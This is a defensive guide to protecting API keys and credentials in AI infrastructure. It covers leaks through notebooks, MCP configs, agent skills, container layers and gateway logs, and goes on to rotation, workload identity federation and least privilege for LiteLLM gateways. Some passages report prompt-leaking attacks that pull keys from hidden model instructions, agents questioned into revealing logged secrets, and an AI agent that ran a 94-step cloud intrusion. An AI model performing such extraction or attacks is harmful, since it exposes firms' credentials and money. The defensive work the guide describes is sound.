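Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that save code, its output and explanatory text in a single file. Wiz found more validated secrets in notebooks than in any other file type during a month-long scan of public repositories. In one example, a developer correctly loaded a key from the environment but then displayed the settings, so the notebook saved the key as output. Teams can install a hook, a script that Git runs before each commit, to clear the output automatically. Git's ignore list cannot exclude only the output because it works on whole files.

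Keys also leak through `.env` files and, increasingly, through the configuration of agent tools. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them worked when detected. This happens partly because several popular setup guides tell users to put the key directly in the file.

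Such a file can expose a key even if nobody publishes the file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reported that the Claude Desktop app on macOS kept its configuration in a file that any user of the machine had permission to read. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* recommends starting the tool from a short script that fetches the key from a vault, which works even if the tool itself doesn't support vaults.

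Agents can also leak secrets, because a model can repeat any text it receives. Chen and colleagues tested this on agent skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts. They sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace in February 2026, picked out suspicious ones and ran them with fake credentials. Of the 520 skills with confirmed problems, 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written. Debugging statements that printed sensitive values caused almost three quarters of the problems in the carelessly written skills. On an ordinary server this output would go to a log, but agent software often passes it to the model, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to extract those values.

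Some developers put API keys in the prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a popular travel planner whose hidden instructions to the model contained an API key for a mapping service. Access secrets made up only 1.6% of the information that leaked from such instructions, but they were the most serious category. To avoid this, developers should have the model only choose which tool to call and have code outside the model add the key to the request.

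### Container layers and hosted demos

A secret deleted during an image build can still be recovered from the image. If one step copies in a `.env` file and a later step deletes it, the later layer only hides the file, and anyone who can download the image can extract it from the earlier layer. Docker's build tool can instead make a secret available to a single step without writing it to a layer. The firm should also list `.env` files and credential folders in `.dockerignore`, which keeps them out of the build.

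In 2025 GitGuardian searched the internet for private image registries that anyone could open without logging in. It found 23,000 secrets, spread across 18% of the images it scanned, and about 15% of the secrets still worked. Some continued to work after the owners closed off access to the registry.

A secret in one image can also spread to many others. Gu and colleagues traced a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate's team to the image of an official Replicate app. The same token was in the images of 76 other apps.

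Hosted demos can leak secrets even if the developer follows the platform's instructions. Gu and colleagues found that any Hugging Face user could read the running logs of any public Space, although the website hid the button for this. Hugging Face masked only its own tokens in those logs. The researchers flagged 936 apps that appeared to print properly stored secrets, checked 500 of them by hand, and confirmed that 94 did. If that rate holds for the rest, about 176 of the 936 were leaking. Another 138 apps logged credentials that their visitors had typed in, such as OpenAI keys. When the paper came out, the platforms had not yet fixed the access to logs.

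### Request logs and traces

An AI gateway handles a key with every request, so a small logging mistake can expose many keys. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes such a fault, dated 18 March, six days before the first malicious release. LiteLLM logged the result of each custom guardrail, a check that an operator adds to inspect requests or responses. Some guardrails returned the entire request, including its headers, and LiteLLM did not remove these before logging. Authorization headers therefore ended up in plain text in its spending logs and in traces (records that follow a request through several programs).

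Administrators could see the spending logs, and anyone with access to the tracing system could see the traces. In many firms, that includes most engineers and often an outside supplier. LiteLLM fixed the fault in version 1.82.3 but could not say how long it had lasted. It told affected users to check which logs they had kept and replace any credentials that might be in them.

In the example firm, the headers would have contained virtual keys, whose budgets limit the damage. But if a developer had been using the master key for convenience, the traces would have contained that key instead.

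Braintrust, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, had a similar fault in its code for recording LiteLLM calls. The traces could include the model provider's credentials. The corrected version records only fields on a list known to be safe. This is more reliable than removing dangerous fields, because LiteLLM accepts arbitrary extra parameters whose names cannot all be listed in advance.

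Masking can also cause outages. In September 2026 a LiteLLM customer had one after developers began passing the gateway's records of failed requests through an existing function that masks credentials. Each record contained a reference to the list it belonged to, so the masked copy roughly doubled in size with every retry, and one process grew to 61 GB. The problem appeared only when a provider kept failing while the gateway's cache was unreachable, so firms should test masking code under failure as well as in normal use.

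### Why deleting a commit does not remove the key

Removing a key in a new commit leaves it in the repository's history, where anyone can look it up. Force-pushing replaces the visible history, but the old commit usually remains on the hosting service.

Git identifies every commit by a hash, and a branch is a name that points to one commit. A force push makes the branch point to a different commit, but the old one stays on the server until the service deletes it. Pull requests can keep the old commit available, and public archives of GitHub activity record many of the hashes outsiders would need to find such commits. GitHub also stores a repository's data together with that of its forks, so a commit can remain reachable after the fork it came from is deleted.

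Wiz found a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, and the token gave access to about 1,000 private models at one of the AI 50 companies. Chen and colleagues reported hard-coded credentials to skill developers, and after 107 repositories had removed them, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks. A hosting service may agree to purge a commit, but it cannot delete copies on other people's machines. The owner should therefore treat a key as public as soon as it is pushed, and revoke it before cleaning up the history. LiteLLM failed to do this with the master key it exposed in May.

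### Scan repositories and images

The first scan should cover the full history of every repository, every layer of every image still in use, and saved notebook output. Private repositories need scanning at least as much as public ones. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Scans should also cover the finished files that the firm sends to browsers, because a scan of the source may miss a key that the build inserts. Of the credentials Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript, 62% were in files assembled by a build tool.

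Scanners look for known key formats or for strings that seem random, and both methods produce false alarms. TruffleHog, the open-source scanner that Demir and colleagues used, flagged about 1.9 million possible GitHub tokens, but only 119 worked. Its pattern matched any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, a format many ordinary identifiers share. Telegram's tokens have a more distinctive format, and 85% of the possible Telegram tokens it flagged were valid.

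Missed secrets are harder to measure. Hugging Face already scanned for secrets with TruffleHog, yet Gu and colleagues found 2,934 different tokens in the source code of its apps. Wiz lists keys that at least one popular scanner missed, including those for Perplexity, Weights & Biases, Groq and NVIDIA. A firm should check that its scanner detects keys from every provider in its inventory, and write its own patterns for internal secrets such as a gateway master key.

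Testing whether a key works helps a firm decide which keys to deal with first, but a failed test does not show that the key is harmless. A scanner cannot test a database password if it cannot reach the database. GitGuardian could not validate 1.3 million secrets, and its risk score rated 17,000 of them as critical. The company has a commercial interest in arguing that unvalidated secrets can be dangerous, but the point about database passwords holds anyway. The owner listed in the inventory should decide whether an untestable match is real, and the firm should treat it as real until the owner answers.

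### Block commits that contain keys

A scanner can run as a hook on each developer's laptop and block a commit that contains a key before it leaves the machine. Developers can skip hooks, so the firm also needs a check on the server. GitHub's push protection rejects uploads that contain secrets it recognises, but it works best for established providers. GitGuardian found 113,000 DeepSeek keys in 2025 and attributes leaks of this kind to the delay before protection covers a new service. A third scan in the pipeline can catch keys that the first two miss, though by then they are already in the repository and need replacing.

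The same checks should apply to code that an AI agent writes. According to GitGuardian, 3.2% of public commits co-written by Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. The difference had almost vanished by December. For much of the year, the agent's commits were about twice as long, which created more opportunities for mistakes.

To test these controls, the firm can create a key for each provider and then revoke it. It should try to commit each revoked key, build it into a test image and send it through the gateway in a header. The server should reject the commit, the image scan should flag the key, and a search of the logs and traces should not find it. The firm should repeat the gateway test whenever it upgrades the gateway or adds a guardrail or tracing tool.

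## Rotating keys and replacing them with short-lived credentials

A secrets manager limits who can read a key, but anyone who has already copied the key can use it until its issuer stops accepting it. Rotating the key helps only if the firm also disables the old one. According to SOCRadar, Trivy's makers had not fully done this before the March attack on LiteLLM. Many services now accept short-lived credentials, which are tokens that expire within minutes or hours, and a firm that uses them has fewer keys to rotate.

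### Rotating a provider key without downtime

The old and new keys must both work for a while to avoid an interruption. Suppose the example firm wants to replace the key its gateway uses for one of its two outside providers.

1. List everything that depends on the key. *Rotate LLM Provider Keys in AISIX Without Breaking Model Aliases*, a guide for another AI gateway, recommends recording which account owns the key, which environments may use it and every model behind it, because several models often share one key.
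2. Create a second key in the same provider account, with the same permissions and spending limit. Put the date in its name.
3. Save the new key in the secrets manager, add it to the gateway beside the old one, and send a cheap test request to each model.
4. Switch the models to the new key a few at a time. If something fails, only those models need switching back.
5. Check the old key's usage in the provider's console. Wait until it has been idle for longer than the gap between runs of the firm's rarest job. If a report runs monthly, that means waiting a month.
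6. Disable the old key without deleting it, if the provider offers this, so that the firm can turn it back on.
7. Watch for 401 errors, the response a service gives when it rejects a credential. Look in the logs of other programs as well as the gateway's.
8. Delete the old key at the provider, remove the stored copies and write the date in the inventory.

This schedule is for planned rotation only. If the firm suspects that someone has stolen the key, it should disable the key at once, even if this causes some errors.

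A gateway makes the fourth step much easier because the example firm's applications hold virtual keys, which stay the same when the provider key changes. LLM Gateway sells a gateway, but its *API Key Rotation* gives a sound account of the alternative, in which developers update environment variables in several services, redeploy them all and try to time the revocation so that users see no errors.

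The virtual keys also need rotating, and software can do this on a schedule. *LiteLLM API Key* explains how Infisical's secrets manager creates and deletes LiteLLM keys at a set interval. The manager needs a LiteLLM key with management rights, so the automation adds a powerful secret. The documentation of Phase, a similar product, shows how to restrict such a key to creating, deleting and looking up keys and checking that the gateway is ready. The restricted key must still belong to an administrator, because otherwise it could not delete keys it had not created.

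The gateway's salt key is harder to replace because it encrypts the stored provider keys. If the firm changed only the salt key, the gateway could no longer read the provider keys. The firm should re-encrypt or re-enter them at the same time, and try this on a copy of the database first.

### What goes wrong during a rotation

Programs often keep using an old key after someone changes it. A program that reads a key from an environment variable normally does so only when it starts, so it needs a restart to pick up a new one. LiteLLM also keeps its provider clients, the objects that send requests to each provider, in memory for ten minutes by default, so a client that started with the old key may keep using it for a while. A developer's post on tech-for-dev lists stale cached keys among the pitfalls of running a LiteLLM gateway and recommends regularly checking that the configured key is the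 one in use. The provider's usage records are the best place to check, because they include requests that never passed through the gateway.

Clearing the cache too soon can also cause failures. In February 2026, a change to LiteLLM made the gateway close clients when their cache entries expired, even if they were still handling requests. Calls to providers failed with connection errors until a fix arrived six days later.

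Another LiteLLM fault from the same month shows why the second key should come from the same account. Some OpenAI responses contain encrypted items that the application sends back with its next request, and OpenAI can decrypt them only for the organisation that received them. When the gateway spread a conversation across keys from different organisations, the follow-up requests failed. A firm that opened a new account for its replacement key would probably interrupt conversations in the same way.

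Forgotten users of a key are harder to find. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, points out that copies are stored in hosting platforms' settings pages, database consoles and AI gateways as well as on laptops. Deleting a copy does not cancel the key. In October 2026 OpenCode Console, a hosted service that stores teams' provider keys, told 1.4% of its users that their keys might have leaked. Users who deleted their keys from the service still had to cancel them with the provider.

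Firms also overlook some of their own keys when they rotate credentials. Zeabur, a small hosting platform, rotated its credentials after a breach in August 2026 but missed its administrator tokens, which had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 customer accounts. Heaton attributes the October breach to the tokens Zeabur missed in August.

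Some providers allow only one active key, so the old and new keys cannot overlap. The firm can check whether a second project or service account in the same organisation can have its own key. If not, it can use the gateway to send requests to its other provider for the few minutes the change takes, provided its customers can tolerate a different model. Otherwise it needs a maintenance window.

### How long a stolen key stays useful

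Suppose a key has a lifetime L and a thief copies it at a random moment during that time. The time left before it expires is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, and averages L/2. If the thief waits for a time d before using the key, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is longer than L.

Martin reported that in the October attack on LiteLLM, roughly four and a half hours passed between the upload of the package and the testing of stolen AWS credentials. This is the best-measured delay, and the table applies it to several credential lifetimes.

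| Lifetime of the key or token | Average time left when stolen | Chance that it still works after 4.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 99.8% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 99.4% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 81% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 0% |

The real delay was probably shorter, since the four and a half hours started with the upload and the malware still had to reach a victim. Even with the full four and a half hours, moving from 90-day to 30-day rotation would have made almost no difference to that attacker. For a stolen key to have only a 50% chance of still working, the firm would have to replace its keys every nine hours, which is impractical by hand.

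Other cases from the same autumn suggest that thieves use AI keys quickly. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, count at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October and link the attacks to large-scale LLMjacking. One of them, Northflank, told its customers on 30 October to assume that an attacker had decrypted their environment variables. According to Heaton, within hours of the warning customers reported that somebody else was using AI keys they had stored there, though the thief may have held the keys for longer.

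The formula is too optimistic if keys tend to leak when they are new. A developer who creates a key and accidentally commits it the same afternoon gives a thief nearly all of L. The formula also applies only if the thief takes one copy and leaves. Malware that stays on a machine can steal each replacement as it arrives, and an attacker who can create new keys needs the stolen one for only a few minutes.

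### What a 90-day rule would have changed at LiteLLM

Attacks can also come months after a key is exposed. The October attacker used LiteLLM's Agent Platform key 136 days after its exposure on 27 May. Under a 90-day rule, the key would have expired by 25 August at the latest, at least 46 days before the attacker used it, and the attacker could not have used it to get the owner's GitHub token.

This holds only if the rule had covered the Agent Platform and a person or program had followed it. The platform was an experiment, and inventories tend to miss experimental systems. Wang and Jensen reported that staff had noticed the leak without revoking the key, so they might have missed a calendar reminder too. An automatic expiry date would have worked whether or not anyone remembered. But outsiders don't know when the attacker found the key. If the attacker had it in June and was in no hurry,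 an earlier expiry date might only have made them act sooner.

### The dispute over fixed schedules

Many organisations rotate keys at a fixed interval, often 90 days, because a policy or an auditor requires it. The main argument for this is that firms do not notice every theft, and a schedule limits how long a stolen key can work. Leaked keys otherwise stay valid for years, as GitGuardian found when it retested secrets from 2022.

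Rotation also gives a team practice at replacing keys. A team that changes a key every quarter knows where the copies are and how long the change takes. Heaton suggests timing a rotation of the firm's most important credential and fixing whatever makes it take more than an hour.

Critics object that each rotation can cause an outage, and that a thief who acts within hours has usually finished before the next rotation. The arithmetic supports the point about theft. The evidence about outages is mostly anecdotal, though the faults described above could plausibly cause them. A team that has broken production by changing a key may also put off the next change, even an urgent one.

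The reasoning behind NIST's password guidance, which people sometimes cite against scheduled rotation, does not apply to API keys. The 2025 edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* forbids services from making users change passwords periodically, and requires a change when there is evidence of compromise. People who must keep choosing new passwords tend to choose weak ones or make small, predictable changes, whereas a provider generates each API key at random.

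For cryptographic keys, NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020) instead tells organisations to give each key a cryptoperiod, the span of time during which they may use it, and suggests one to three years for a private signing key. The right length depends partly on how many copies of the key exist and how much harm its theft would cause. NIST generally favours shorter periods, but warns that frequent changes can increase the risk where people distribute keys by hand and make mistakes. An API key is closer to a machine-generated password than to an encryption key, so it fits neither document exactly, and neither sets a 90-day limit for it.

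For the example firm, rotating stored keys every 90 days seems worthwhile if software handles most of the process. Rotation provides fallback protection against forgotten leaks, but it is a poor defence against credential-stealing malware. For that threat, the firm needs spending limits, fast revocation and, where possible, credentials that expire within an hour.

### Exchanging an identity token for a short-lived credential

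Replacing keys every hour by hand is impractical, so platforms have automated it. The usual method uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one system verify an identity for another. A platform such as GitHub or Kubernetes signs a statement about a running job, and another service accepts the statement in place of a stored key. Providers call this workload identity federation.

Suppose the firm's pipeline tests its assistant every night against an OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes the setup and the exchange.

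1. An administrator tells OpenAI to trust GitHub's identity tokens. They create a service account for the test job and a mapping, a rule that specifies which tokens may act as that account.
2. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. As OpenAI's *GitHub Actions* explains, the job's configuration must grant it the permission `id-token: write`, which despite its name does not let the job change the repository.
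3. GitHub returns a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text. Its fields, called claims, identify the issuer, the service the token is meant for, the repository and the branch.
4. The job sends the JWT to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, the request also includes the identifiers of the trusted provider and of the service account that the job wants to use.
5. OpenAI checks the signature with GitHub's public keys and compares the claims with the mapping. If everything matches, it returns a short-lived access token.
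6. The job uses the access token like an API key. To get another, it has to repeat the exchange with a valid identity token.

The firm now has no OpenAI key to store for this job. A thief who copies the access token can use it until it expires but cannot renew it, because OpenAI does not issue a refresh token.

### What the receiving side must check

The exchange is only as safe as the checks on the identity token. The table lists them, with what each one prevents.

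| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the issuer's public key | Anyone could write a token |
| The issuer is the one that the firm registered | A token from some other identity system would work |
| The audience claim names this service | Another service that received a token from the job could use it here |
| The token has not expired | An old token from a log would still work |
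| The subject and other claims match the intended job | Other people's jobs on the same platform could get in |
| Nobody has exchanged the token before | A thief could exchange a copy of it |

The firm must configure the fifth check most carefully. All jobs on GitHub's public service have the same issuer, so a rule that matched only on issuer and audience would admit jobs from strangers' repositories. The mapping must at least specify the firm's repository, and usually the branch as well.

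In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the pattern `repo:my-org/my-repo:*` accepts a job from any branch of one repository, and a second condition limits access to the main branch. A mapping with only the pattern would have given a token to the jobs that LiteLLM's October attacker ran from temporary branches with their own pipeline instructions. OpenAI also refuses to issue a token if more than one mapping matches, so that a job cannot combine the permissions of two mappings.

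Token rules vary by provider. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, an identity token with a unique identifier works only once by default. Access tokens last an hour by default, but administrators can choose a lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, and the setup wizard suggests ten minutes. An access token also can't last more than twice the identity token's remaining lifetime, with a minimum of one minute, so a job that presents an identity token with five minutes left gets at most ten minutes of access.

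### Which services accept identity tokens in 2026

The three largest cloud platforms, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, accept tokens from outside issuers. On each platform, an administrator registers the issuer and limits which audience and subject its tokens may contain, according to sysdesign-wiki's *OIDC federation for cloud access*. *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key* notes that Microsoft's identity service, Entra, both accepts tokens from other issuers and issues tokens that other services can accept.

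Model providers now also support workload identity federation. Anthropic announced in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) that the feature was generally available from 17 June and covered every endpoint of the Claude API. OpenAI's API accepts identity tokens from Kubernetes, the main clouds and pipeline services. It also accepts client certificates. Federation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is still in beta, and OpenAI has to enable it for each workspace. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, limits federation to Business and Enterprise plans, according to its *Workload identity federation*.

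The example firm could therefore remove the provider keys from its pipeline jobs now. If its gateway can perform the exchange, the firm can also stop storing provider keys in the gateway's database, and there would have been none there for the October malware to copy. If the gateway can't perform the exchange, those keys stay in the database and need the rotation procedure above.

### Moving a job off its key, and what can fail

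Anthropic's instructions for moving from a key to federation resemble an ordinary rotation. A firm sets up federation while the old key still works, removes the key from every place that supplies it, confirms that the job is using federation, and then deletes the key.

The confirmation matters because Anthropic's client software uses an API key in the environment before it tries federation. If somebody leaves the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in an old shell profile, the job runs normally and the firm may believe it has stopped using the key. The command `ant auth status` shows which credential is in use. Codex uses the opposite order, with federation taking priority whenever either of its two settings is present.

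Short lifetimes also make a job depend on more services. Anthropic's software tries to get a new token two minutes before the old one expires. If that fails, it keeps using the old token, but reports an error if it has no replacement 30 seconds before expiry. With ten-minute tokens, an outage at the identity provider can stop the job within minutes. One-hour tokens give staff more time to react, but they also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

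Retry loops also commonly cause errors, because a job that presents the same identity token twice fails Anthropic's single-use check. An administrator can turn the check off, but this removes replay protection from every rule for that issuer, so it is better to fetch a fresh token for each attempt.

The identity provider must also rotate its signing keys. It should publish the old and new public keys together for a while so that tokens recently signed with the old key stay valid. OpenAI caches a published key set for ten minutes and fetches a new copy if a token is signed with an unfamiliar key. If the firm uploaded the key set by hand, as it might for a cluster that cannot be reached from the internet, it must upload the new key before the cluster starts signing with it.

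Federation does little against malicious code running inside the job, because that code can request its own token or copy the one issued to the job. In May 2026, attackers stole the publishing token from the release pipeline of TanStack, a set of open-source JavaScript libraries. TanStack's maintainers, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said the token was stolen at the moment the pipeline created it. The attackers therefore had the token's entire lifetime to use it, and a few minutes are enough to publish a package.

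### OpenAI replaces its signing certificates twice

Some credentials are hard to rotate because software on other people's machines depends on them. Twice in the spring of 2026, OpenAI had to replace the certificate it uses to sign its Mac apps. macOS uses the signature to check that an app comes from OpenAI. Apple also notarizes apps, which means it scans them for malware and records its approval.

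The first case began on 31 March, when attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. An automated job in OpenAI's signing process downloaded and ran it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser. OpenAI concluded from the order of events in the job that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

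OpenAI blamed two settings. The job referred to an outside component by a movable tag instead of an exact commit, and it set no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age makes an installer ignore releases until they have been public for some time.

OpenAI delayed revoking the certificate because macOS would then block new downloads and launches of every app signed with it, including genuine copies on customers' computers. It released newly signed versions, announced the problem on 10 April and gave users until 8 May to update.

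In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to stop anyone notarizing new software with the old certificate. macOS would then block a fake app by default, but users could still override the warning, so some risk remained for the 38 days between the exposure and the deadline. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse, and it reported none.

The second case came five days after that deadline. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated 13 May, disclosed that malware from the attack had reached two employees' computers. The attackers took a limited number of credentials from source code repositories that those employees could open. The repositories also contained signing material for OpenAI's apps on macOS, Windows, iOS and Android. OpenAI re-signed all the apps, but only Mac users had to act, this time by 12 June.

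After the Axios attack, OpenAI began introducing stricter package settings, including a minimum release age. Six weeks later, the two computers had still not received them. OpenAI said the new settings would have prevented the download. Because the rollout was unfinished, the company needed an outside forensic investigation, temporarily restricted code deployment and had to change certificates on four platforms for a second time.

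The certificate change also inconvenienced customers. Mac users faced two compulsory updates within five weeks, and the notices were easy to confuse because the April one listed the first version of each app with the new certificate, while the May one listed the last version with the old. On the evening of the second deadline, Onizuka (2026) was still warning French readers in *ChatGPT sur Mac* that the app would stop working without the update.

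## Limiting what serving engines, gateways and staff can reach

Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them, but an automated attacker needs very little time. In December 2026, Amazon published results from a decoy server that appeared to offer tools for fetching cloud credentials. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that an AI agent tested the decoy credentials within ten seconds and took 94 actions in under 13 minutes. A ten-minute token would have been valid for most of that session.

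A firm has to limit what each credential can do. Least privilege means giving each person, job or service only the permissions its task needs. This reduces the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach after stealing one secret or taking over one machine.

An intrusion in November 2025 shows the harm unnecessary permissions can do. Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an attacker who found AWS credentials in public storage and gained administrator rights in under ten minutes. besthub.dev's *How AI Cracks AWS in Under 8 Minutes, Rendering Cloud Defenses Useless* adds that the victim had probably created the stolen account for automated tasks on Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models from several developers. The account could also change Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. The attacker changed a function that had excessive permissions so that it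 created a new administrator key, then used 19 AWS identities and ran models at the victim's expense. Tighter permissions on either the account or the function would have stopped the attacker from gaining administrator rights this way.

### Four identities in the example firm

The table compares four of the firm's identities. The third column lists common shortcuts and does not come from a survey.

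| Identity | What it needs | What it often gets | Blast radius before trimming | Blast radius after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | One model's files, and requests from the gateway | The GPU machine's cloud role and open internet access | Other cloud storage and any reachable internal machine | The model and the prompts sent to it |
| Gateway | Two providers, the engine and its own database tables | A role for every model, full database rights and unlimited provider keys | All models on the account and all data on the database server | Permitted models up to a spending limit, and the gateway's own records |
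| Deployment job | Permission to update a few named programs | Cluster administrator | Every program and secret in the cluster | Those programs and the secrets near them |
| On-call engineer | Logs, restarts and rollbacks | Permanent administrator rights | The firm's whole cloud account | Interruptions to the service, and whatever the logs contain |

The serving engine's access is the easiest to restrict. The engine doesn't need to call the Kubernetes API, and the only cloud service it needs is the storage that holds the model. If a separate job copies approved model files to a read-only volume, the engine needs neither a Hugging Face token nor internet access.

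Limiting what the gateway can reach is harder because its purpose is to hold credentials. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway that probably began with two known vulnerabilities. The attackers ran commands as the gateway and searched its environment variables for provider keys, the master key and the database address. They used the database address to copy the tables of model settings and virtual keys. They also prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining and added an SSH key so they could return.

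Reducing the gateway's access would have prevented only part of this. The gateway has to read its own tables, so an intruder who controls it can read them too, but narrow database rights would have protected any other data on the server. Microsoft recommends running the gateway under its own service account, keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables, and making the database unreachable from the public internet.

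The deployment job mostly changes which image version a program runs. The firm can limit the job to one namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster, but a job that can change a program can usually make that program mount any secret in the same namespace. The gateway should therefore have its own namespace and a separate deployment identity. A single credential can also give broad access outside the cluster. Martin reported that the token stolen from LiteLLM in October gave the attacker control of all the company's repositories.

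On most nights the on-call engineer only has to read logs, restart a program or roll back to the previous release. The firm can grant permanent rights for those tasks and let the engineer request administrator rights for an hour when something else goes wrong. An attacker who stole the engineer's ordinary session could then interrupt the service but could not create new identities or read the secrets manager.

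### A cloud policy for a single model

Suppose the firm buys one of its outside models through Bedrock. The gateway's cloud role then needs permission to call that model. This AWS policy grants it:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1::foundation-model/amazon.nova-micro-v1:0"
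    }
  ]
}
```

`Action` names the one operation the role may perform, and `Resource` names the region and the model. AWS denies anything that a role's policies don't allow, so a role with only this policy can't list storage, start machines or call another model. The firm has to check that the role has no other policies, because AWS combines the permissions from all its policies. An application that streams its answers also needs the action `bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream`. For some models, Bedrock requires callers to go through an inference profile, which routes requests between regions, and the policy must then name the profile as well.

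Thieves test stolen AWS credentials on Bedrock. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting decoy credentials on fake servers. One operator stole 53 of them in six days and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried to call Bedrock's cheapest generative model. A policy that allows only a different model would block this test and leave a denied request in the logs. A thief who guessed the allowed model could still run it without any limit from the policy, because AWS permissions control which operations are allowed but not how much they cost.

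An overly broad role also makes other break-ins worse. In July 2026 the security company Darktrace described a hijacked machine called "LiteLLM-Proxy" whose cloud role had access to Amazon Bedrock. According to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), the attackers used the machine to mine cryptocurrency. They could probably have used its role to run models at the owner's expense too.

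### Separate gateway keys for each team

Microsoft advises firms to give each team its own virtual key with a spending limit and never to share the master key. In the example firm, the team that writes the assistant might have a key that works for all three models, while the support team's key works only for the firm's own model. If the support team's key leaks, nobody can use it to run up charges with the outside providers.

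The length of the budget period matters as much as the amount. If a key has a budget of $3,000 a month, a thief can spend all of it in one night. A budget of $150 a day allows about $4,500 in a 30-day month, but if the firm stops the thief on the second day, the thief can spend at most $300. A daily limit may interrupt the service on a busy day, so the firm should send a warning well before a key reaches it.

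Gateway budgets do not apply to a stolen provider key, because the thief can send requests directly to the provider. The firm therefore also needs a spending limit in each provider's console. Some providers' limits only send an alert, so the firm should check whether its limits stop spending before relying on them.

### Setting the limits in the cluster

Kubernetes and the cloud network can enforce most of the remaining limits. The table gives a setting and a test for each one.

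| Limit | Setting | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One service account per program | A separate account name in each pod's configuration | No two programs use the same account |
| No unneeded Kubernetes token | `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | The pod contains no service account token file |
| No access to the machine's cloud role | A rule blocking `169.254.169.254` from pods | A request to that address from the pod times out |
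| No root | `runAsNonRoot: true` and `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | `id -u` inside the container returns a number other than 0 |
| Outbound traffic only to named hosts | A rule denying all outbound traffic, with exceptions through a filtering proxy | A request to an unlisted site fails, even by IP address |
| Inbound traffic only from expected callers | A network policy that admits the gateway to the engine's port | The engine does not answer a request from another pod |

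The address in the third row belongs to the cloud metadata service, which gives programs on a cloud machine temporary credentials for the machine's role. If pods can reach the service, every pod on the machine has the machine's permissions, whatever its own service account allows.

This is a particular problem for gateways because they forward requests. Wiz researchers found that administrators of a LiteLLM gateway can create a route to any web address, including internal ones (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*). An attacker with administrator access can use such a route to steal cloud credentials. LiteLLM does not treat this behavior as a vulnerability and has not changed it, so the operator has to block the address on the network.

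The newer version of AWS's metadata service requires callers to obtain a session token first and can keep replies from leaving the machine. This stops many simple attacks, but a pod that shares the machine's own network can still reach the service, so such pods need extra attention. The blocking rule does not apply to Google's Kubernetes service when its workload identity feature is on. That feature replaces the metadata service with one that returns the pod's own identity at the same address, so blocking it would cut off the credentials the pod is supposed to use.

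Root is the user account that can do anything on a Linux system. A container that runs as root is still confined, but flaws in that confinement are easier to exploit. Switching to an ordinary user sometimes prevents an engine from starting because root owns its cache folder. Changing the folder's owner fixes this, but some operators instead give the container full privileges, which is less safe than leaving it running as root.

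Containers should also have no access to the Docker socket, the local channel through which programs control Docker. Microsoft investigated a break-in at the workflow tool Kestra in which attackers used a mounted socket to read the environment variables of the other containers on the machine.

Outbound rules can stop stolen data from leaving and malware from downloading more tools. Kubernetes' built-in network policies work with IP addresses and pod labels, and some network plugins don't enforce them. To allow traffic by host name, the firm needs a firewall or proxy that checks names. It should also control DNS lookups, because the attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case hid messages in the subdomains their malware looked up. Even a good allowlist has gaps, since malware in the gateway may be able to send data to the attacker's account at an allowed provider that accepts file uploads.

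### What happens to exposed gateways

Many firms leave their gateways open to anyone on the internet. Shriki reports that Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet in 2026 and found that 9.6% of them, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no login. The share among all LiteLLM installations is probably lower, because the scan covered only gateways that Wiz could reach from outside. LiteLLM is widely used, though, and Wiz found it in about a third of the cloud environments it monitors.

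Anyone with LiteLLM's default key could take over the gateway's container, as well as use models for free. LiteLLM let administrators write guardrails in Python, and the gateway ran that code as root. LiteLLM has since released a fix, and also changed a setting that made every visitor an administrator when no login was configured.

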